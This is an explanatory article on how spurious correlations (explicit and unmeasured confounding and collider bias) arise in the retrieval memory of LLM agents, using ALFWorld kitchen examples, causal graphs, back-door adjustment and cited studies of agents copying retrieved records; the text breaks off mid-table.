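# Spurious correlations in the memory of LLM agents: explicit confounding, unmeasured confounding and collider bias

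## How does an agent's memory work, and when is a correlation in it spurious?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses a series of actions. Before each action, the model reads its context, a block of text containing the task, the events so far and anything else the program supplies. The context has a limited length, and the program discards it when the task ends. Developers therefore often give an agent a memory, a store outside the model. The agent writes records of past tasks to this store, and during a later task the program copies some of them into the context.

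A retrieved record may be relevant to the new task, or it may only be correlated with success. If most of the successful attempts in memory happen to mention a certain countertop, the countertop is correlated with success even though it contributed nothing. A spurious correlation is an association between two variables that does not come from either causing the other. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies this idea to agent memory and sorts the cases into three causal patterns: explicit confounding, unmeasured confounding and collider bias. Telling them apart requires some causal graph theory.

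### A tomato, a fridge and a record

ALFWorld is a simulator in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built it (*ALFWorld*, 2020) by joining a visual household simulator to a text-game engine, so that each room exists both as images and as words. It has 120 rooms, 30 of them kitchens, and six types of task, including "Heat & Place" and "Cool & Place". The agent sees only what is near it and often has to search drawers and cabinets. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands in its agent's instructions, from "go to" and "open" to "cool [object] with [object]". The simulator translates a command like "cool" into several physical movements.

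One Cool & Place task reads "put a cooled tomato on the countertop". *The Trap of Trajectory* prints a successful attempt at it in six steps:

1. The agent looks around and sees a fridge, a sink, countertop 1 and countertop 3.
2. It goes to countertop 3, where there are a tomato and an apple.
3. It takes the tomato.
4. It goes to the fridge, which is closed.
5. It cools the tomato with the fridge.
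6. It puts the tomato on countertop 1, and the simulator reports that the task is complete.

The sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory. This one is shorter than most, as ALFWorld trajectories in the same paper range from 9 to 49 steps and average 20.1. The record of the attempt contains the task sentence, the room label ("kitchen-10"), the six actions, the observation after each action, and the word SUCCESS.

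The steps in that record mattered in different ways, but the record doesn't show the difference. The simulator's rules define what each command changes, and "cool" is the command that cools the tomato. The walk to countertop 3 was necessary only because the tomato was there that day, and in another kitchen it will be somewhere else.

Suppose the agent later gets the task "put a cooled apple on the countertop", in a different kitchen. The simplest way to find useful records is by similarity of text. In the system that Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, describe, a language model adds keywords, tags and a short description to each new record. A text encoder then turns the whole note into an embedding, a list of numbers which comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. When a new task arrives, the encoder does the same to the task's text, and the system compares the two lists by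 their cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (e_q · e_m) / (|e_q| |e_m|)

Here e_q and e_m are the embeddings of the new task and a stored note. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system takes the k notes with the highest values; Xu and colleagues mostly set k to 10. The tomato record should rank high for the apple task, since both texts are about putting a cooled object on a countertop. The formula compares wording and has no term for why the earlier attempt succeeded.

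A graph memory adds links between records. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for teams of agents. Each node is a past task, stored with its text, its status (Failed or Resolved) and a log of the agents' messages to one another, and links join related tasks. A search finds the k nodes whose text is most similar to the new task, then adds their direct neighbours. It also retrieves general lessons that an LLM distilled from those tasks, and an LLM selects the most relevant logs and trims them. A search for the apple task can therefore find the tomato record through its link to a record with similar wording, even if the tomato record's own wording is very different.

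*The Trap of Trajectory* contrasts the two designs as similarity search and graph traversal, but they overlap. G-Memory begins with a similarity search, and A-MEM also stores links between notes. Both designs rank records by some association with the new task, and neither checks whether anything in the record caused the result, which is what matters for spurious correlations.

The search results then go into the model's context as ordinary text. In one of the prompts that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives for such systems, the memory comes before the question, and each A-MEM memory is written as a triple of text, keywords and context. The model reads "countertop 3" in the same text as the apple task.

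### The variables

Seven letters are enough to describe what can go wrong.

| Letter | Meaning | In the household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| X | memory cue: a feature of a retrieved record | the record mentions a fridge, or a pickup at countertop 3 |
| Y | outcome: what is true of the task | whether "go to fridge" is the correct next action, or whether the attempt succeeds |
| A | the agent's action | the command that the agent types after reading its context |
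| Z | real cause of the outcome | cooling the tomato |
| C | shared cause that the records contain | the task type, Cool & Place |
| U | shared cause that the records lack | how well tuned the agent was that made the record |
| S | selection: whether a record was stored or retrieved | the search prefers short records |

Y and A need separate letters because a memory can change what the agent does without changing what it should do. For example, an agent may well go to the fridge because a record mentions one, but whether it should go there depends on the task. *The Trap of Trajectory* uses Y for the agent's action or prediction, then in the next sentence puts the correct action in the same role.

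### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram in which the nodes are variables and an arrow from one to another means a direct causal effect. No sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, add two conditions. A missing arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect in any individual case, and any common cause of two variables on the graph must also be on the graph, whether or not it is measured. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, likewise says that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since an arrow that is present means only that there may be an effect, of any strength.

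Three variables in a row can be joined in three ways.

In a **chain**, one variable affects another through a middle variable. The command to cool the tomato (Z) lowers the tomato's temperature (M), and the temperature determines whether the attempt can count as a success (Y): Z → M → Y. Across many attempts, the command and success are associated. But if the command works solely through the temperature, then among attempts in which the tomato ended up cool, knowing that the agent gave the command no longer helps to predict success. Looking only at cases where a variable has a given value is called conditioning on that variable, and conditioning on the middle of a chain removes the association between its ends.

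In a **fork**, the middle variable causes both ends. In Hernán and Robins's example, smoking makes people carry lighters and also gives them lung cancer. Carrying a lighter is therefore associated with lung cancer even though lighters are harmless, and the association disappears among non-smokers. In the kitchen, the task type (C) is the common cause. A cooling task causes the search to return records that mention a fridge (X) and makes "go to fridge" the correct action at some point (Y), so the structure is X ← C → Y. Among cooling tasks alone, a mention of the fridge doesn't help predict the correct action.

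In a **collider**, both arrows point into the middle variable, and conditioning on it has the reverse effect: it can create an association between two causes that had none. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently, so knowing how one fell doesn't help in guessing the other. Suppose a truthful witness then reports that at least one coin shows tails. Three equally likely results remain: heads and tails, tails and heads, or tails and tails. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second is equally likely to show either side. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives an example for agents, in which the pickup place (X) and efficient cooling (Z) can both make a trajectory short. A search that favours short records (S) conditions on this common effect, so the structure is X → S ← Z.

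| Shape | Are the ends associated? | And after conditioning on the middle? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: Z → M → Y | yes | no |
| Fork: X ← C → Y | yes | no |
| Collider: X → S ← Z | no | yes, in general |

A rule called d-separation extends these three cases to larger graphs. It applies to every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path by itself, and conditioning on the collider, or on anything downstream of it, removes that block. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated, and Pearl proved in 1988 that they are then statistically independent. The proof assumes that a variable is independent of everything it does not cause, once its direct causes are known.

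The clause about downstream effects applies here. The pickup place and the cooling affect the number of steps, which affects whether the search returns the record. An agent that sees only the records the search returned has conditioned on a consequence of the step count, which is enough to open the path between the pickup place and the cooling.

Inferring a blocked path in the graph from independence in the data reverses the rule and requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which Hernán and Robins discuss. Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel exactly. In their example, a heart transplant raises the risk of death in women and lowers it by as much in men, so no association appears overall. Faithfulness can also fail when one variable completely determines another, which is common in simulators. In ALFWorld, for example, a successful "cool" command always makes the tomato cool.

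### Looking at cases and changing them

Conditioning selects cases and leaves the world as it was. Intervening sets a variable to a value, whatever would otherwise have determined it. In Pearl's formal treatment, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some background noise. For the fork in the kitchen the equations are

x = f_X(c, u_X) and y = f_Y(c, u_Y),

where u_X and u_Y are independent noise terms. The intervention do(X = x₀) deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x₀ in its place and keeps the rest. On the graph, this cuts every arrow into X. So P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases in which X happens to have the value x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone gives X that value in every case.

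If Y is the correct action, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) differ. "Go to fridge" is the correct action unusually often when the retrieved record mentions a fridge, because most of those cases are cooling tasks. But if a programmer pasted a record about a fridge into the context of every task, including heating tasks, the correct actions would not change. The equation for Y does not contain x, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y), although P(y | x) ≠ P(y). An association is spurious when it is present in the records but intervening on the cue would not change the outcome.

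The word "spurious" is a little misleading. Karl Pearson used it in 1899, but Hernán and Robins object that these associations are not fictitious. They prefer the wording of the statistician Udny Yule, who described them as associations "to which the most obvious physical meaning must not be assigned." A mention of the fridge does predict that the fridge is the right place, as long as the search keeps matching cooling records to cooling tasks. The prediction fails when the search returns a cooling record for a heating task. This can easily happen with "Put a hot tomato on the countertop", which is worded much like the cooled-tomato task. The record then points to the fridge, although the task calls for the microwave.

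An intervention on an agent's memory can change what is stored or what is retrieved, and the two are not equivalent. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, draw the memory as a causal graph over time and write storing and forgetting as do-operations on the store. Storing a record replaces the old store with the old store plus that record. In their graph, the store affects the model's output only through what the search retrieves, so adding a record that no search ever returns does not affect the output. The new task's query affects both what is retrieved and how the task turns out, which is again a fork.

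Often nobody can intervene, and the question becomes whether the records alone can show what an intervention would do. Pearl's back-door criterion answers it from the graph. To find the effect of X on Y, look for a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- no variable in the set is an effect of X, direct or indirect;
- together the variables block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X (a "back door").

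Given such a set, here written C, one can compute the result of the intervention by averaging over its values:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

In the kitchen fork, the task type satisfies both conditions. Within one task type, the cue carries no information about the correct action, so P(y | x, c) equals P(y | c), and the sum equals P(y). The formula therefore correctly shows that the cue has no effect.

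### The three patterns

With these tools the three patterns fit in three lines:

```
Explicit confounding      X <-- C --> Y           C is in the records
Unmeasured confounding    X <-- U --> Y           U is not in the records
Collider bias             X --> S <-- Z --> Y     only cases with S = 1 are seen
```

The association between X and Y is still spurious when C or U affects Y through the real cause, Z. For example, a cooling task (C) leads a competent agent to cool the tomato (Z), and the cooling leads to success (Y), so the full path is X ← C → Z → Y.

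Explicit and unmeasured confounding both involve a shared cause of two variables, and they differ in whether that cause is recorded. An agent's memory records the task type, so one can compare runs on the same type of task, but it usually doesn't record how well tuned the agent was. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives the example of agents that explore a room in a spiral. In its account, well-tuned agents both explore this way and succeed more often, so the spiral is correlated with success in memory even though it doesn't help. The back-door criterion requires a recorded variable that blocks the path X ← U → Y, where X is the spiral, U is the tuning and Y is success, and the records don't contain one.

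In collider bias, the only path between X and Y starts with an arrow out of X, so it is not a back-door path, and it is blocked at S. Over all attempts, the pickup place and success are therefore unrelated, and there is nothing to adjust for. The spurious correlation comes from conditioning on S, which the back-door criterion's first condition forbids because S is an effect of X. An agent that reads only retrieved records cannot avoid this, since the search has already conditioned on S.

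Hernán and Robins give three structural reasons for two variables to be associated: one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone has conditioned on an effect they share. Leaving out causation, which isn't spurious, the structural sources of spurious correlation are explicit confounding, where the records contain the shared cause, unmeasured confounding, where they don't, and collider bias, which comes from conditioning on a shared effect. Larger examples can combine these patterns. Chance can also produce a correlation, which no causal graph explains. Such correlations shrink as the number of cases grows, but when the model sees only ten retrieved records, Countertop 3 may turn up in seven of them by luck.

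### Why a false link matters more in memory

Even without memory, language models can follow a misleading cue in the task text. *The Trap of Trajectory* names two things that memory adds, one of which is persistence. A misleading cue in an ordinary context disappears with that context, whereas a stored record can be retrieved for every similar task until it is deleted or rewritten. Rewriting does not always help. In A-MEM, a new note can prompt the language model to revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of neighbouring notes, so a coincidental detail from one attempt can end up in the description of another. G-Memory distils general lessons from groups of tasks, and a lesson drawn from records containing a spurious correlation may preserve the correlation but omit the details that would have exposed it.

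The other is feedback. The agent's action becomes part of the next trajectory, and the next trajectory becomes a record:

```
cue X today --> action A today --> new record --> cue X in a later task
```

The graph is still acyclic because each arrow runs forward in time, as in Behnam and Wang's graph. But the agent helps to produce the evidence it will later read. Suppose the retrieved records suggest that successful agents visit the fridge first. The agent with the apple task goes to the fridge, finds no apple, fetches one from a countertop, returns to the fridge, cools the apple and succeeds. The store now holds one more success that began at the fridge.

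*The Trap of Trajectory* concludes that a passing error turns into a self-reinforcing bias. That depends on whether following the link makes the attempt fail. If it does, and the memory keeps failures as G-Memory does, the new record is evidence against the link, at least when a later search returns it. The detour to the fridge only adds a few steps, so the memory never records a failure that could correct the link.

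## If the agent reads a memory and follows it, is the memory not a cause of its action?

Yes, it is a cause. The model reads the record before it chooses a command, and if a different record would have led to a different command, the record is a cause of that command. The spurious correlation is between the record and Y, the action the agent ought to take. *The Trap of Trajectory* uses one letter for both the agent's action and the correct one, and this causes a problem in its microwave example. The example is the kitchen fork again, with a heating task and a microwave in place of a cooling task and a fridge. The agent learns the shortcut of going to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. The paper describes the memory content as having no causal relationship to the action, which is true of the correct action but not of the agent's own action, because the agent goes to the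 microwave in response to the record.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's procedure for collecting false links. The procedure builds a causal graph from trajectories, with variables that include the memory state and the agent's response at each step. It keeps a pair of variables only if they are associated and no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. An accurate graph has an arrow from what the agent reads to what it does next, so a retrieved cue and the response it prompted could qualify as a pair only if the graph wrongly omitted that arrow. The definition is consistent if Y is the correct action or the success of the recorded attempts, and the paper's worked ALFWorld cases use success.

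### One graph for the task, another for the agent

```
The task       X <-- C --> Y
The agent      X --> A <-- task text <-- C
```

Here X is the mention of a microwave, C the task type, Y the appliance that the task calls for and A the appliance that the agent goes to. Suppose that half of the tasks are heating tasks and half are cooling tasks, that the search returns a record of the matching type nine times in ten, and that the agent always goes to the appliance in the record. Then:

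P(Y = microwave | X = microwave) = 0.9

P(Y = microwave | do(X = microwave)) = 0.5

P(A = microwave | do(X = microwave)) = 1

The 0.9 is the association in the records, and the 0.5 is the share of heating tasks, since pasting in a record does not change what a task calls for. But pasting a microwave record into every task would send this agent to the microwave every time. The association is not causal in the kitchen, but the agent has turned it into a rule, and following that rule causes its actions. As long as the search keeps matching records to tasks, the agent is right nine times in ten and its success rate looks good. If the search began to return records at random, the agent would be right half the time.

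Success needs some care. Whether the current attempt succeeds depends on whether A matches Y, so a record can change the result by changing A:

```
X --> A --> success <-- Y
```

A spurious correlation, such as the one between countertop 3 and success, is a pattern in the recorded attempts. Reading about countertop 3 can still cause a later attempt to fail if the agent keeps searching there in a kitchen where the tomato is in the sink.

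The cleanest way to measure the strength of the arrow from X to A in real agents is to hold the task fixed, change the memory and see whether the action changes.

### Agents that copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long sequences of tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patient records (2,392 questions), AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 cases), and the CIC-IoT agent names the type of attack in network traffic (1,200 cases). Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks from its memory and read them, with their outputs, as worked examples. The more closely the retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.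 For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity of two questions by comparing their embeddings, and the similarity of two programs with a plagiarism detector.

This correlation alone does not show that the agents copy. Similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory and answered well would also produce the correlation. This is another fork, in which the content of the task is the common cause. Many of the plots also show running averages, and both averages can rise just because the memory fills up.

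Another experiment with AgentDriver avoids the problem. Xiong and colleagues kept the tasks and the choice of records the same, but replaced the path stored in each record with the true one. The agent immediately did better than when it read its own earlier outputs, so the contents of the records were changing what it did. When the agent stored all its outputs, the gap widened over the run because it imitated flawed paths, stored the results, and later imitated those too. Adding random noise to the paths in a fixed memory also made performance drop within 500 tasks.

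If agents copy their records, it matters a good deal what goes into the store. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules, with these success rates in percent:

| What the memory holds | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting records only | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every new attempt as well | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| New attempts that an LLM judge approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
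| New attempts that match the true answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two agents and made no real difference for the third. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) revised the study, and Ida (2026) lists the new figures in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group. The CIC-IoT results are now much further apart, at 59.9% with everything stored, 71.5% with the starting records and 85.4% with strict selection. A fourth, synthetic agent, which predicts the values of a hidden linear function, scores 55.5%, 67.5% and 71.0% under the same three rules.

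The strict rule requires the true answers, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have. It also filters whole records by their results, so a coincidental detail in a correct record gets through. In the revised study, some apparently correct records were of little use as examples, or even misleading. One remedy in the 2025 version is to delete a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and done badly on average. With strict selection, these deletions raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. With the LLM judge as evaluator, they lowered the scores of the other two agents.

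Deleting a record may come too late if the agent has already generalised from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent draws a rule from its trajectories, acts on it, and then draws a new rule from the resulting trajectories. An error in the first rule returns in the new one and can outlast the faulty knowledge it came from.

### Do repetitive memories cause failure, or do hard tasks cause both?

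Some agents store advice to themselves. In a design called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short account of what went wrong, and it reads these accounts when it tries the same task again. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, analysed existing logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. Fifty tasks required at least one reflection. For each of these they calculated a repetition rate:

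repetition rate = (reflections after the first that nearly duplicate an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

In 16 tasks the rate was 0.5 or more. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those tasks, and none named the object the task was about. One of the tasks was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator restated the task before every attempt.

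Over the 50 tasks, the repetition rate had a rank correlation of 0.808 with the number of attempts the agent needed. Bad memories could explain this, but so could difficulty. An agent that cannot do a task will fail often and run out of new things to write:

```
repetition <-- difficulty --> attempts needed
```

Part of the correlation also comes from how repetition is measured. An agent that fails only once writes a single reflection, which has no earlier one to repeat. The 34 tasks with lower repetition rates took 1.5 attempts on average, so many of them could not have had a high rate.

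To separate the two explanations, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each attempt, with a limit of ten attempts. The agent solved two of the tasks in one attempt each, compared with 7 and 8 in the logs, but still failed the other 14. They conclude that memory had hurt the agent on those two tasks and that it could not solve the other 14 whatever its memory held. If so, task difficulty is a serious rival explanation of the correlation.

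Even the two successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A Reflexion agent has no reflections to read on its first attempt, so reflections cannot explain why the first attempts failed in the logs and succeeded in the new runs. Seven or eight attempts at a task the agent can solve in one still suggest that the reflections hindered it, but a convincing test would need many repeated runs.

The results table makes the other 14 doubtful too. Its column for the original logs lists how many attempts the agent needed to solve each of the 16 tasks. The values run from 2 to 14, and 12 of them are below 10. Yet the summary row for the same column lists 0 of 16 tasks as solved, and according to the text, the agent solved none within ten attempts. The values add up to 121, the number of reflections, so each one appears to count the failures before a success. An agent that never solved a task should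 have failed 15 times and written far more than 2 or 3 reflections on it.

Read this way, the original agent, whose memory was full of wrong reflections, solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, and the agent without memory solved 2. Dixit and colleagues also tested agents with two improved kinds of reflection, which solved 2 and 3 tasks, and ordinary Reflexion with the newer GPT-4o-mini, which solved 2. All the new runs did about equally badly, with or without memory, so the gap is more likely due to some difference in set-up between the old logs and the new runs than to the wrong reflections. If so, comparing the old logs with the new runs tells us little about memory.

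The new runs can still be compared with one another. In the best of them, a program extracted the failed commands from each trajectory and put them into the prompt for the reflection. The repetition rate was 0.10, against 0.64 in the logs, and 86% of the reflections named the right object. But the agent solved only one more task than it did with no memory, which suggests that difficulty was the main obstacle, at least in the new set-up.

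### Irrelevant memories that change an action

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, held the task fixed and changed only the memory. They wrote 105 professional scenarios, each ending in a tool call (a structured command with parameters). The model received each scenario with no memories, with five or six neutral memories about the user's private life, or with five or six that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue with a tool that can check the data in a "quick" or a "comprehensive" mode. The user's reading habits are irrelevant to how carefully the catalogue should be checked. X changes while Y stays fixed, so any systematic change in the call is an effect of X on A.

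Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical parameters for which a model chose a worse value with memories than without them. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with biased ones. Shared wording explains part of the increase, since a memory about quick reading resembles a parameter value called "quick". When each scenario received biased memories written for a different one, the difference in this share between biased and neutral memories fell from 43.0 to 17.7 percentage points in GPT-5.4, but only from 74.2 to 63.2 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

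They also examined the internal activations of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They compared runs with explicit instructions to show a trait against runs with instructions to show its opposite, and found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait. Biased memories shifted the activations in the same direction, so in this model a remark about the user had much the same effect as an instruction. Pushing the activations back as the model chose the parameter restored the correct value in 49 of 66 altered calls.

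These rates are a worst case because an LLM rewrote the scenarios over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how often the effect occurs in deployed systems. The memories are personal preferences, with no shared cause that links them to the correct parameter. The results therefore show that X can affect A when X has no connection with Y, but not how a false link gets into memory.

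### Memories that agents don't use

In more ordinary conditions, the arrow from X to A can be very weak. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 software repair attempts by a coding agent with one of three memory systems, in four configurations. The agent solved between 72.65% and 73.35% of the tasks with memory, compared with 72.95% without it. An LLM judge then reviewed the memory entries that had reached the agent's context. Depending on the system, an average of 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Of the 714 entries the agent acted on, the judge rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and could not decide on the other 213.

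Only 3 of the 16 harmful entries made claims that the evidence contradicted. Another 5 contained irrelevant guidance that the agent followed, such as a procedure for a different bug, which sent it to the wrong component. With a false link, too, the record can be true while the agent's inference from it is wrong.

The judge counted an entry as used only if the agent acted on a specific detail that it could not have got elsewhere, openly credited the entry, or changed direction as the entry advised immediately after reading it. The judge could easily miss a memory that only tilted a choice between "quick" and "comprehensive", so the count of used entries is probably too low. Detecting such influence requires varying the memory on purpose, as Dabas and colleagues did and as Behnam and Wang do by randomising retrieval. The nearly equal success rates limit how large the net effect could be, but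 gains and losses could have cancelled out.

Coding agents probably depend less on memory than AgentDriver does because they have more to check it against. AgentDriver reads one past case, which contains a path in the same form as the answer it must give. A coding agent can open the files and run the tests, and a bad suggestion often fails those checks. A household agent is in between, since it can look inside the fridge but gets no signal that a detour was unnecessary.

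## How does a recorded shared cause link a memory to the right action?

In the microwave example from *The Trap of Trajectory*, the shared cause is the task type, "heat and place". A heating task tends to bring back records of earlier heating tasks, which mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to the microwave" the right command at some point.

In a hypothetical example, an agent does 100 heating tasks and 100 tasks of other types, and at one point in each it has to decide where to go next. In 90 of the heating tasks and 10 of the others, its memory search has returned a record that mentions a microwave. The microwave is the right next stop in 80% of the heating tasks; in the rest, the agent still has to find the food or has already heated it. The microwave is the right next stop in 10% of the other tasks, where the agent is delivering something to it. Within each group, these percentages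 are the same whether or not the search returned such a record.

| Task type | With the cue | Microwave is right | Without the cue | Microwave is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Other | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 73 (73%) | 100 | 17 (17%) |

Across all tasks, the microwave is the right choice in 73% of tasks with the cue and 17% of tasks without it. Within each task type, the two rates are equal. The 56-point gap arises entirely because nine in ten tasks with the cue are heating tasks, compared with one in ten without it.

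Back-door adjustment corrects the mix by giving each type a weight of one half, its share of all tasks:

P(y | do(cue)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

P(y | do(no cue)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

This is also the overall rate, since the microwave is right in 90 of the 200 tasks.

The adjustment relies on the 20 tasks in which the search returned the "wrong" kind of record. If every heating task came with a microwave record, there would be no heating tasks without the cue to compare with. The need for such comparisons also limits what one can adjust for. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives a version of the formula that averages over all the direct causes of X, which is always enough if all of them are measured. In an agent's memory, the direct causes of what the search returns are the query and the contents of the store, and the program has both. But an ordinary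 similarity search always returns the same records for the same query and store, so no two cases share these causes and differ in the cue. One has to adjust for something coarser, such as the task type, or add randomness to the retrieval.

### The same example as a correlation

*The Trap of Trajectory* measures such links with a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between X and Y after removing what C accounts for:

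ρ_XY·C = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC ρ_YC) / (√(1 − ρ_XC²) √(1 − ρ_YC²))

X is 1 if the cue is present, Y is 1 if the microwave is the correct choice, and C is 1 if the task is a heating task; each is 0 otherwise. The table gives ρ_XY = 0.563, ρ_XC = 0.800 and ρ_YC = 0.704. The product of the last two is 0.563, so the numerator is zero. The correlation between the cue and the correct action therefore falls from 0.563 to 0 once the task type is known.

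A partial correlation can be zero even when the cue and the right action are associated within task types, because it averages over the types. If the microwave were 10 percentage points more likely to be right with the cue than without it in heating tasks, and 10 points less likely in the others, the two associations would cancel in this example. For categories such as task type, the paper prescribes conditional mutual information instead, which is zero only if the association disappears within every type.

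### What the cue is worth to an agent

Suppose one agent goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, and goes elsewhere otherwise. It makes the right choice about the microwave in 73 of the tasks with this cue and 83 of those without it, or 78% overall. A second agent ignores its memory and goes to the microwave in every heating task and no others. It is right in 80 heating tasks and 90 others, or 85% overall. Giving the second agent the cue would not help, because within a task type the cue carries no information about whether the microwave is the right choice.

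The cue would help an agent that didn't know the task type, because it raises the chance of a heating task from 50% to 90%. But ALFWorld agents can tell the task type from the task sentence. Shridhar and colleagues generate these sentences from templates, and the heating templates always contain "hot" or "heat".

The two agents differ much more when the search changes. If the cue appeared in only 10 heating tasks and 90 other tasks, the first agent would be right 22% of the time, while the second would still be right 85% of the time.

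In some ordinary ALFWorld tasks, the cue does not match the task type, because the templates name a destination as well as a treatment. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) includes the task "cool some potato and put it in microwave". It shares the word "microwave" with the heating records, so the search may well return them. But the agent has to take the potato to the fridge first, and an agent that follows the cue goes to the microwave without cooling it. If it also copies the "heat" command from the record, it does the opposite of what the task asks. *VIPER* (2025) includes the reverse case, "put a hot potato in fridge", where the fridge is only the destination.

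The microwave example also has a second shared cause, the destination, which affects both the search and the correct action. Adjusting for task type alone leaves it in place. Suppose the ten "other" tasks with the cue are exactly the ten in which the agent is delivering something to the microwave. Within the "other" type, the microwave is then right in 100% of the tasks with the cue and 0% of those without it. Adjusting for task type gives 90% with the cue and 40% without, an apparent effect of 50 points, although pasting in records still changes nothing. This is still explicit confounding because the destination is in the task sentence, but whoever does the adjusting has to think of including the destination.

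### Agents that have the task type and don't use it

An agent with the task sentence in its context could behave like the second agent above, but Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that it would in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took 150 situations from ALFWorld runs, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the model that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still issued a command in 81.3% of responses. When the recent history suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after reaching a shelf, it issued a command in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when the next step was open.

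Some of these commands may be harmless exploration. A second experiment is closer to the problem of the cue. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on recorded trajectories, then replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong and kept the rest of the context the same. As training went on, the models repeated the recorded action more often in most settings. One model correctly restated its task, to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone in a drawer. The misleading context in these experiments was the agent's current attempt, with no retrieved memories, so they show only that a model can have the task type in its context and still base its action on other text.

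Text that names a place can have an especially strong effect on an agent's actions. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) added a hint about the object's location to the task given to a trained 7-billion-parameter agent. When the hint was false, the agent went to the named place first in all 134 unseen games. Its success rate was 91.8% without a hint, 99.3% with a true one and 64.9% with a false one.

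Following retrieved records is usually a good policy, which is partly why the shortcut is hard to remove. In *MemComposer* (2026), retrieving records by similarity raised a small model's success rate on unseen ALFWorld games from 25.6% to 76.7%. Instructing agents to distrust their records would lose much of that gain.

### Does visiting the fridge first predict success?

The benchmark in *The Trap of Trajectory* includes an ALFWorld case of explicit confounding. The cue is that the agent visited the fridge first, the outcome is success, and the shared cause is the task type, Cool & Place. The correlation between the cue and success is 0.62, but it drops to 0.03 given the task type.

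The two numbers are consistent only if the 0.62 correlation comes from a pool of several task families, in which cooling runs both start at the fridge and succeed more often than the rest. The paper describes the pattern as "within" the Cool & Place family, which cannot be right. Every run in one family has the same task type, so task type cannot explain differences between those runs, and conditioning on it would leave the correlation at 0.62.

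They would have to succeed a great deal more often. If the task type explains the whole correlation, the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, so ρ_XY = ρ_XC × ρ_YC. Since ρ_XC cannot exceed 1, the correlation between being a cooling task and succeeding must be at least 0.62. The paper draws its causal graph from 1,200 expert runs, 200 of each type, so cooling tasks make up one sixth of them. With success rates s_c for cooling, s_o for the other types and s overall,

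ρ_YC = (s_c − s_o) × √(1/6 × 5/6) / √(s(1 − s))

Even if every cooling run succeeded, the other types could succeed at most 21% of the time for this to reach 0.62.

Published success rates by task type are far from that. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and for ExpeL, which also draws lessons from past runs. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports them for an agent that uses a model of its environment. Shridhar and colleagues report them for BUTLER, an early agent that they trained separately on each task type. The last column applies the formula to these rates, weighting each type equally and assuming that all cooling runs, and no others, begin at the fridge.

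| Agent | Success in cooling tasks | Average of the other types | Correlation that cooling could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with Qwen3-235B | 38% | 65% | −0.21 |
| ExpeL with Qwen3-235B | 100% | 89% | 0.14 |
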